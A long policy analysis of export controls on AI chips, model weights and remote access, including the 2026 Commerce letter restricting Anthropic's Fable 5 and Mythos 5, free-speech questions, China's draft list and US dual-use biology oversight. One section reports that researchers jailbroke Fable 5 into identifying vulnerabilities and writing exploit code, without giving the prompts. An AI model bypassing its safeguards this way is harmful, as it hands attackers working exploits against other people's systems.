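BIS also inspects buyers in person. In recent years it has completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, covering every kind of controlled item worldwide. It stations about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2025 one of them was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Checks also need the host government's cooperation, and a policy in place since October 2022 gives BIS some leverage to get it. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS is prepared to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American suppliers wary, and to move it to the Entity List after another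 60 days.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro, a server maker, over a Southeast Asian customer that had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. The prosecutors alleged that the group sent servers on to China and set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. They did not charge the company. If the allegations are true, the scheme defeated the simplest check, visiting a building and counting the machines.

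Chips are among the easiest goods to regulate by end use because they are expensive, they carry serial numbers, few companies make them, and the largest models need thousands of them in buildings with enormous power supplies. Even so, a buyer's promise about how it will use them has been worth little unless someone checks it. The promise is mainly useful later, as evidence. Prosecutors can use a false end-use statement against the customer that signed it, and a seller that received a suspicious one can no longer claim it had no warning. Both benefits depend on having an identifiable customer who signed a statement.

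## Export controls applied to AI models and their weights

A developer that publishes model weights has no customer to sign an end-use statement. When a developer keeps its weights and sells access instead, lawyers disagree about whether serving foreign customers counts as an export. The US government tried to control weights in January 2025 and access in June 2026, but abandoned both attempts.

### The published exclusion

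The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the published exclusion in *§ 734.7 Published*. Unclassified technology or software counts as "published", and falls outside export control, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Release through libraries, open conferences or public websites qualifies. So does sending a manuscript, an algorithm or a computer-readable dataset to a journal, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

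Section 734.7 does not mention model weights, but posting them on Hugging Face for anyone to download and share fits its wording. Weights posted this way are no longer subject to the regulations, so no control list, end-use rule or "is informed" letter applies to them. An American developer would need no licence even if it were certain that a Chinese military laboratory would download its model. Its staff would still face separate rules that restrict Americans from personally supporting weapons or military-intelligence work, even with items outside the regulations.

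The exclusion exists partly because it is futile to control what anyone can get, and partly to protect free speech. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the exclusion as writing First Amendment values into the regulations. But it has an odd effect on upstream artifacts. Suppose two universities each build a dataset that could help someone design a toxin. The first posts its dataset publicly, while the second shares its dataset only with scientists who apply and promise not to pass it on. Because the second university has restricted dissemination, its dataset stays subject to the regulations, and it has to check where each applicant is and what they want the data for. These checks are rarely a heavy burden for an unlisted item, but the first university, which took no precautions, doesn't have to make them.

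### The 2025 control on closed weights

In its last week, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list for the first time. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a category for the weights of "closed" models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the category covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly double the number used to train the most advanced models of the time. BIS used computing power as a stand-in for a model's ability because it is much easier to measure.

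Exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allies. Under an exception, companies from those countries could have held the weights without a licence anywhere except embargoed countries, if they stored them in facilities that met security standards. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced with American-controlled chips. The basic requirement was a list-based control that applied regardless of the model's intended use.

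BIS exempted open weights because it had concluded that the benefits of letting people publish models outweighed the risks for the time being. Another Commerce Department agency had recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open weights rather than restrict them. A control on published weights would also have conflicted with section 734.7.

The exemption also affected closed models. BIS did not want to require a licence for weights when anyone could download something equally good, so the rule left out any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open one. If the best open model performed like one that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence. The rule thus turned marginal risk into a threshold that rose automatically as open models improved. A foreign laboratory could therefore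 have lifted the American control on some closed American models by publishing a good enough open model.

BIS closed one obvious gap: a company could have taken an open model, trained it much further in private and called the result open-weight. BIS controlled the closed result if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the model's total training operations. Fine-tuning with 10^25 operations would not have brought a model under the control, but doubling the training of a 10^26-operation model would have.

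Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. The rule was not formally repealed until the remote-access rule of November 2026. For those eighteen months, the weights control remained in the regulations but companies did not have to comply with it, so there is no evidence of how it would have worked.

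### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic put Fable, which had strong safeguards, on general sale, but gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

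Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak" that bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. With specific prompts, they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

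On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The public learned the letter's legal basis when Bloomberg printed it four days later.

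David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the government had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), however, reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit. These were Anthropic's own tests of its own product, but if they are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk, whatever the model might do without its safeguards.

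Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable, the public model, remained blocked. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to future models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

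Meanwhile, the Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech had asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The legal-technology company had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), it argued that the order went beyond the export control and emergency powers statutes. A week later the order was no longer in force, which made a ruling on whether it was lawful much less likely.

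### Whether access is an export

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things that the Commerce Department might want to control: a model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. A user in Toronto can get answers from a model running in Virginia without the weights leaving Virginia.

The weights are the easiest to fit into the regulations, but controlling them would mainly have affected foreign employees and hardly affected Fable's customers, who never receive them. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein points out that this might have shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

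Some model outputs could themselves be exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether a human or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes an experiment in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several kinds of military equipment. In at least one category, each model produced information that would probably be controlled under the stricter rules for weapons. The institute used no jailbreaks, but it did not build anything to check that the answers were right.

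The published exclusion would not always protect a developer. An answer to one user is not publication, and a model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that no one has published. But such a rule would be very hard to enforce, because deciding whether one technical document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the decision also depends on the reader's nationality. Commerce did not take this approach. In its letter, it named the two models but did not mention particular answers or any controlled item that those answers would help someone make.

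Commerce treated access itself as an export, which was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing, which took the opposite view, were still on the agency's website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

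The Harvard Law Review essay makes two more points against Commerce. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. The deemed export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce might reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through "distillation", which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release, just as the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make object code one.

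Commerce has a better argument, but it would need a new statute or rule to support it. The cloud opinions dealt with customers who rent computers to work on their own problems. A customer of Fable or Mythos also gets expertise. Someone who cannot write an exploit can get one from the service, and a government that would require a license to sell the exploit has a reason to care about the service that writes it. Reddie makes the related point that the export system assumes a thing moves from one country to another, whereas here access to a capability crosses the border.

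Anthropic could not have relied comfortably on the published exclusion either, although the Harvard essay suggests it as a plausible way to avoid the controls. This is because millions of people could talk to Fable, but nobody outside the company could download, share or inspect it.

### An end-use power without an end user

The letter relied partly on section 744.22, the rule on items meant for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about such use. But the letter covered every foreign person in every country, so it required a licence for a nurse in Denmark but not for a dishonest American citizen. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence use it had in mind.

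According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce normally uses such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment going to specific customers. This one named no customer and worked like an entry on a control list, but it covered only one company's products. Other firms' models stayed on sale, including some that could find the same flaws.

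The problem went beyond careless drafting, because an end-use control depends on someone being able to tell one user from another, and neither Commerce nor Anthropic could do that for a public product with a huge number of accounts. Officials knew only that some user, somewhere, might repeat the jailbreak for a hostile government. A rule based on such a general risk has no natural limit, so this one covered everyone who wasn't American, and in practice it affected Americans too. The approach worked better for Mythos, which had few users, all of them known, so the second letter could include a list of names.

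The letter's other basis was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Before controlling such technology, officials are supposed to consider whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). If Kimi K2.7 could do what the Amazon researchers got Fable to do, the first and third considerations weighed against the order.

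Acting quickly had some merit, since a published rule takes months. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks believed, two and a half weeks without Fable would have been a small loss. Rozenshtein concluded that the case depended on a disputed fact, whether Anthropic's filters worked, and that Congress should create a proper process for settling such disputes. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

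### Code and weights as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", where someone needs official permission before speaking. Export licensing has faced First Amendment challenges on this ground before.

In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and he sued after officials told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials wide discretion without firm deadlines or proper court review. The court later withdrew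 the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules before the case could be reheard.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, got a more lasting ruling. Officials told him he could send the printed textbook chapter containing the code abroad without a licence, but would need one to post the same code online. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code also makes computers do things, so the government may regulate that function if the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Section 734.7 still reflects the encryption dispute, as some published encryption software remains subject to export control unless it meets certain conditions.

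The closest precedent for model weights involves guns. In 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for a pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department ordered the group to take them down. The group sued, and in 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the order while the case went on, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish the files, but several states sued to stop that. Since 2020, Commerce has controlled such files through a second exception to the exclusion for published material. Software or technology for producing a firearm stays under control, even on a public website, if it is "ready for insertion" into a machine that will make the gun or its frame.

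The gun exception depends on function, so a book about gunsmithing remains uncontrolled, as does a drawing that a machinist has to interpret. BIS could write a similar exception for weights, which are also files that do nothing until a machine runs them. Describing the controlled function would be much harder, because a general model does thousands of things, whereas a gun file only makes a gun. Such an exception also does little once copies have spread, and copies of the gun files were on the internet years before the exception existed.

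Legal scholars disagree about whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to communicate with each other, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law against distributing dangerous weights targets what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. Another Lawfare article replies that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be pure speech, in which case courts would apply their most demanding test, which few laws survive. The first view is more persuasive about the file itself, but the second becomes stronger if a rule singles out models for the opinions they produce. No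 court has settled the matter.

Vagle (October 2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, although he accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech. American courts have established what those protections usually are. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly if they wanted to ban a film, and carry the burden of proof. Other cases require clear standards, so that an official cannot refuse a licence because he dislikes the applicant.

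The June letter would have failed on almost every count. It was confidential, it set no standard that Anthropic could meet, and a customer brought the only court case. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over Pentagon work, and some commentators suspected that the letter was a punishment. Published standards and review by a judge would have helped settle whether they were right. These safeguards would also have slowed the government down, and speed was the letter's main advantage.

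### China's draft list

China, whose companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas. Foreigners could still use restricted models through a website, an app or an API, so Beijing's position on access was the opposite of the one in the letter to Anthropic.

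The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, much as section 734.7 does. It also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which seems to be where it differs from the American rules. The exemption does not cover unreleased models, so if the final version requires even a simplified licence for a new release, Chinese officials will be able to review some models before release and block them. An American developer, by contrast, can put its weights outside export control by publishing them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

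| Measure | Unpublished weights sent abroad | Published weights | Use through a website or API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US regulations | Licence for some users, uses and destinations | Outside the regulations | Not an export, in BIS's opinions of 2009–2014 |
| US rule of January 2025, never enforced | Licence above 10^26 operations, with exceptions for allies | Exempt | Not covered |
| US letter of June 2026, withdrawn | Licence for every foreign person | Did not arise, since Anthropic had published neither model | Licence for every foreign person |
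| Chinese draft of October 2026 | Licence for listed technologies | Exempt if already public | Not covered |

The commerce ministry said that one of its aims was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Washington restricts what China can buy, and Beijing may also want something to restrict in return. The draft lets officials decide how strictly to apply the simplified procedure, and the effect on open weights will depend on their decisions.

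### Control before publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tough controls on China, names four chokepoints: chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and knowledge of how to build models. It aims to slow China down rather than stop it, and to use the time gained.

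Controls on chips and memory affect every later stage of AI development and do not depend on predicting what a particular model will do. Unpublished weights are also a reasonable target. The 2025 rule would have governed an American company that wanted to place a powerful closed model in a foreign data centre, which is a deliberate act by a known firm with a known recipient. The rule's security standards for storing weights would also have made theft harder, and they probably mattered more than the licence requirement, which would not have stopped thieves.

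Know-how is harder to control because people carry it in their heads, and many of those people are foreign. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that the June letter locked most of them out of their own models. This is an overstatement, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the letter did not cover. Even so, a laboratory that loses a large minority of its researchers overnight is in serious trouble. Universities and defence firms usually handle this with a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and requires a log. A plan would have been far less burdensome than the letter, and Commerce could require one without excluding anybody.

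Others doubt that controlling models is worthwhile. Truth on the Market argues that export controls on models fail at a high cost. Cremean thinks many controls on AI software would be ineffective, but she wants regulators to keep reviewing the question as the technology changes. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that a Chinese laboratory advertised a freely downloadable rival the day after Fable was shut down. The critics are more convincing about shutting down a finished commercial product. Controlling an unpublished model with abilities that no open model yet has might gain some months, though whether those months are worth much depends on how they are used.

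None of this deals with a developer in the United States that wants to publish its weights. Chip controls do not affect it, and a licence for exporting closed weights ceases to matter once the weights are open. To control that release, BIS would need a third exception to section 734.7 that kept weights with a specified dangerous ability under control even after publication, and the developer would have to ask permission before publishing. Just Security objects that controls on open models would oblige developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access in any ordinary sense and do little about misuse by Americans. Such a rule would also be a prior restraint if courts decided that weights are speech. A licence could keep dangerous weights from spreading only if it were required before publication, which is when the constitutional objection to requiring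 one is strongest.

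## Oversight of dual-use research: judging likely results in advance

American biologists and their funders deal with hazardous work before publication, mostly without licences. The federal government funds much of the country's infectious disease research, and refusing to fund an experiment raises far fewer constitutional problems than forbidding a scientist to publish the results. Since 2012 the government has used its role as a funder to make researchers and funding agencies judge what an experiment is likely to produce and what somebody could do with the result.

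### Seven experiments and two bird flu papers

The approach goes back to a 2004 report by a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, credit the Fink report with describing the risks of "dual use" biology and recommending review of "experiments of concern". The seven kinds of experiment would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help somebody turn it into a weapon. Six of the seven describe what happens to the microbe, not the scientist's purpose, since a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker might do the same experiment.

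In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams wanted to find out whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic, and if they identified the mutations responsible, health officials could watch for them. But someone could use the same information to make the virus, and it could also escape from a lab by accident.

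Both teams had finished their experiments and written their papers before anyone asked the American government's biosecurity advisory board for its view. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out the methods. Nobody found a practical way to send the full details only to the scientists and officials who needed them, and in March 2012 the board accepted revised versions, which the journals published in full. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before sending his final manuscript to *Science*, a step that the American exclusion for published information generally makes unnecessary. Flu researchers had voluntarily stopped such work during the dispute, and according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they resumed about a month before the American government released further rules in February 2013.

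### "Reasonably anticipated"

The government issued its first policy in March 2012, during the dispute. It covered 15 microbes and toxins and seven kinds of result similar to the Fink committee's. According to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), research was "of concern" if one could reasonably anticipate that it would provide knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. A 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying this research and writing plans to reduce its risks.

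Under the definition, reviewers must expect the experiment to produce dangerous knowledge, but it is enough that somebody *could* misapply it. The definition sets no probability for misuse, so reviewers do not have to identify potential misusers or estimate how many there are, a number nobody knows for a new upstream artifact.

In autumn 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories added to concern about such research, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, counts 21 projects or awards affected by the pause and describes the review system that followed in 2017. An agency in the health department had to refer any proposal it was considering that was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential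 pandemic pathogens" for review by experts from across the department. The experts advised the agency, which could ignore their advice.

The 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* merged these systems, lengthened the list of microbes and defined "reasonably anticipated". A result meets the definition if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", but not if it is "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This threshold is much lower than the "high probability" in American export law, but higher than the AI Act's "may result". The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it.

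### The July 2026 policy

Its replacement, the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system. The outcomes are:

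- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life
- disrupting immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to useful drugs or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
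- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

That phrase contains all three tests: "seeks" tests intention, "achieves" tests what actually happened, and "substantial risk" tests foresight. Any one is enough, so the ban can cover a scientist who did not intend the result. All three concern what the experiment does to the microbe, not who later uses the results. A researcher who makes a virus more transmissible to design a vaccine "seeks" that outcome as much as someone building a weapon does. Her purpose counts only through a footnote under which reviewers weigh a contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

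Research that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes can still be funded if an independent panel reviews it and confirms that it falls outside the ban. The policy therefore needs two thresholds, but it defines only the lower one. It defines "has the potential" in the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but it does not define "substantial risk". Suppose virologists see a one-in-twenty chance that growing a flu virus alongside antibodies will produce a strain that escapes existing vaccines. That chance is not trivial, so the work at least needs review. If the chance is also substantial, the government cannot fund the work, and careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether it is.

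| Policy | Microbes covered | Likelihood required | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed microbes and toxins | "Reasonably anticipated", undefined | Funding agencies, and institutions from 2014 |
| 2017 | Enhanced pathogens able to cause a pandemic | "Reasonably anticipated", undefined | Funding agency, with non-binding advice |
| 2024 (replaced) | A longer list, plus any pathogen with pandemic potential | "Reasonably anticipated", meaning a non-trivial likelihood | Institution and agency, and sometimes the department |
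| 2026 | Any biological agent | "Substantial risk" for the ban; non-trivial likelihood for review | Researcher, institution and agency, with advice from an independent panel |

### From attestation to audit

Suppose the virologist with the antibody experiment works at a university and applies to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. She must first decide whether her proposal meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. If it might, she and a university committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.

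If NIH is interested, she and the committee write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to include changes to the experiment that avoid the banned outcomes, such as using a weakened strain that cannot spread. Better locks and computer security are not enough. The documents go to the independent panel, which serves every federal agency and draws on experts in fields from molecular biology to law enforcement. It should answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in an expedited review for an emergency or a national security need. The panel only makes a recommendation. The funding agencies that receive its advice also set it up, so it is less independent than its name implies.

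Once the work is funded, the committee checks it at least once a year. If the virus does something unexpected that may bring the work under the ban, the virologist must stop immediately and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours. "Achieves" can work as a test here because she still has the virus in her freezer when she learns what it can do.

Most applicants will attest that their work raises no concern. Agencies review these attestations for the proposals they are considering, and the panel may audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of the negative ones each year, with no minimum. Even if the panel audited the maximum, about three out of four false attestations would go unaudited.

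If a researcher violates the policy, the government can cut off the grant and bar the researcher or the institution from federal life-science money for up to five years. It may also treat one scientist's violation as her employer's. Grants will state that compliance is "material" to payment, which makes it easier to sue over a false attestation under the False Claims Act, and that act allows triple damages. A scientist can lose her funding for failing to recognise that her work had become dangerous. The policy doesn't give her a written defence of lack of knowledge, which an exporter who honestly misses a clue can argue.

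### Private money and computer models

The obligations depend on federal funding. An institution that receives any federal funds for life sciences must evaluate all of its work in the field and report privately funded gain-of-function research to its main funder every year. Institutions without such funds are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, although not doing so may affect their chances of getting grants or contracts later. The policy states that stopping privately funded work would take a new statute. Until Congress passes one, a company can use its own money for an experiment that the government would refuse to fund at a university.

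For upstream artifacts, the more important gap is the exemption for purely computational research. Scientists may use federal money to develop biological models and software, and even to design new forms of biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves an "entity of concern" (a country, institution or individual on a government list). The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the designed agent in a laboratory.

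Suppose a federally funded group trains a model to propose changes to a virus's outer proteins that would hide it from antibodies, and publishes the weights. The exemption covers that group. A second group, also federally funded, has to go through attestation and review to build one of the proposed viruses. A third group builds the same virus with private money, and the policy doesn't apply to it. Reviewers therefore see only the second group's project, and don't examine the model that both virus-building projects relied on.

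There is a reasonable argument for limiting binding rules to laboratory work. A design on a screen cannot infect anyone, many designs would fail if anyone built them, and the same models help people develop vaccines. The 2024 policy also left computational work out of its binding rules and offered voluntary guidance instead. But a virus in a freezer is much easier to contain than a published file of weights, so this approach puts the strictest rules on the item that is easier to control. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

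### Whether reviewers can agree

A foreseeability test depends on the judgment of the people applying it, and there is little evidence about how well they judge. GAO found in 2023 that the health department had never defined "reasonably anticipated", which allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent" interpretations. Between 2017 and September 2022, agencies referred just three proposals for departmental review. All three were about influenza and came from the same NIH institute. Two were projects from 2013 that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and NIH funded the third only after the applicants switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. The low number of referrals may mean that very few scientists propose such work, or that agencies were missing it. GAO concluded that without a standard, the department had no assurance that it was seeing every proposal it should.

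In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to Reno, Nevada, for two days of discussion about the 2024 policy. One participant asked how anyone was supposed to define "directly" or "reasonably". Another expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently. A third pointed out that university labs change the range of hosts a microbe can infect "all the time", using organisms that need only moderate precautions, and feared having to review every *E. coli* experiment on campus.

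The workshop's invited participants were discussing a policy that had not yet taken effect, so their comments show that practitioners expected to disagree, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require giving the same proposals to several committees and comparing the answers. Still, the 2024 policy's written definition of "reasonably anticipated" did not reassure the participants. The definition relies on the term "non-trivial", which is also vague. One participant suggested borrowing from intelligence agencies, which grade their confidence in a judgement. American intelligence analysts also attach numbers to words, so that "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. An agreed range would not make the estimates accurate, but it would show whether two committees disagreed about the virus or only about what the word meant.

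The practitioners also asked for worked examples from real experiments. These would probably help more than another definition, because a committee can compare a new proposal with an old one even when it can't quantify the likely results of either.

### The dispute over the 2026 wording

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He is less happy with its successor, whose implementation he said could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the new policy was meant to chill infectious-disease research generally. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports oversight but objects that the new policy defines its categories broadly, and that shutting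 down the work they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

Tuberculosis research gives some idea of how much work broad wording can cover. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the government paused 40 projects in 2025 over possible gain-of-function work, about half of them on tuberculosis. The disease spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, and the 2024 policy had expressly left the bacterium off its main list. Officials paused the projects under the 2025 executive order, before the new policy existed. The policy kept the pauses in place, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

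The policy's supporters have a good argument against relying on lists. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. A list leaves out whatever nobody has thought of, and a participant in Reno worried that people would treat anything off the list as fine. Lists are also awkward in an emergency. Officials told GAO that adding the new COVID-19 virus to the government's list of dangerous agents would have burdened the clinics and laboratories responding to it with inspections and paperwork.

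Some would also ban certain work outright. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argues that some research is too risky to pursue at all, and that the government should hold everyone in biomedical research accountable for assessing risk. Some ethicists agree that no laboratory can rule out human error, and other scientists think safer methods could deliver many of the same benefits. Virologists answer that harmless substitutes often fail to show how a dangerous virus behaves.

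Broad wording is defensible in a rule that only sends proposals to an expert panel, since a mistake delays the work by a few months. It is much harder to defend in a ban enforced by a five-year loss of funding, because a scientist who can't tell a substantial risk from a non-trivial one has good reason to choose another topic.

### An equivalent for AI research tools

Some of this approach would transfer easily. A published list of dangerous results gives developers something definite to look for and spares them from guessing who their users will be. Such a list works best for a narrow tool. A committee can ask whether a protein-design model is likely to propose working toxins, much as it asks whether a virus is likely to spread. A general model can do too many things for a list of seven results to cover, and a committee could check it only for a few of the worst.

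The policy already requires universities with potentially dangerous federally funded work to set up review committees, which could also examine biological design models if they added someone who understood machine learning. Makers of general models and hacking tools have no comparable system outside their own companies. GAO's criteria for effective oversight include structural separation between the reviewer and the organisation it oversees, which a company's safety team lacks. An outside panel would have to limit its reviews to a narrow set of cases, because Hugging Face alone holds far too many models for anyone to spend 90 days on each.

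The right stage for review depends on the tool. If a model is to be trained specifically to help viruses escape antibodies, reviewers can judge it from the proposal, before anyone collects the data, because the plan shows its purpose. Restricting the data is another option. A general model's abilities are hard to predict before training, so review is more useful afterwards, when the developer can test what the model would add to an attacker's abilities. The H5N1 dispute is a discouraging precedent for review this late, but a model is easier to share selectively than a scientific paper. The advisory board could not find a way to release only part of a method, whereas a developer can keep the weights and let vetted scientists use the model on its own computers. The 24-hour reporting rule also works only while somebody controls the artifact, which for a model means until the developer publishes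 the weights.

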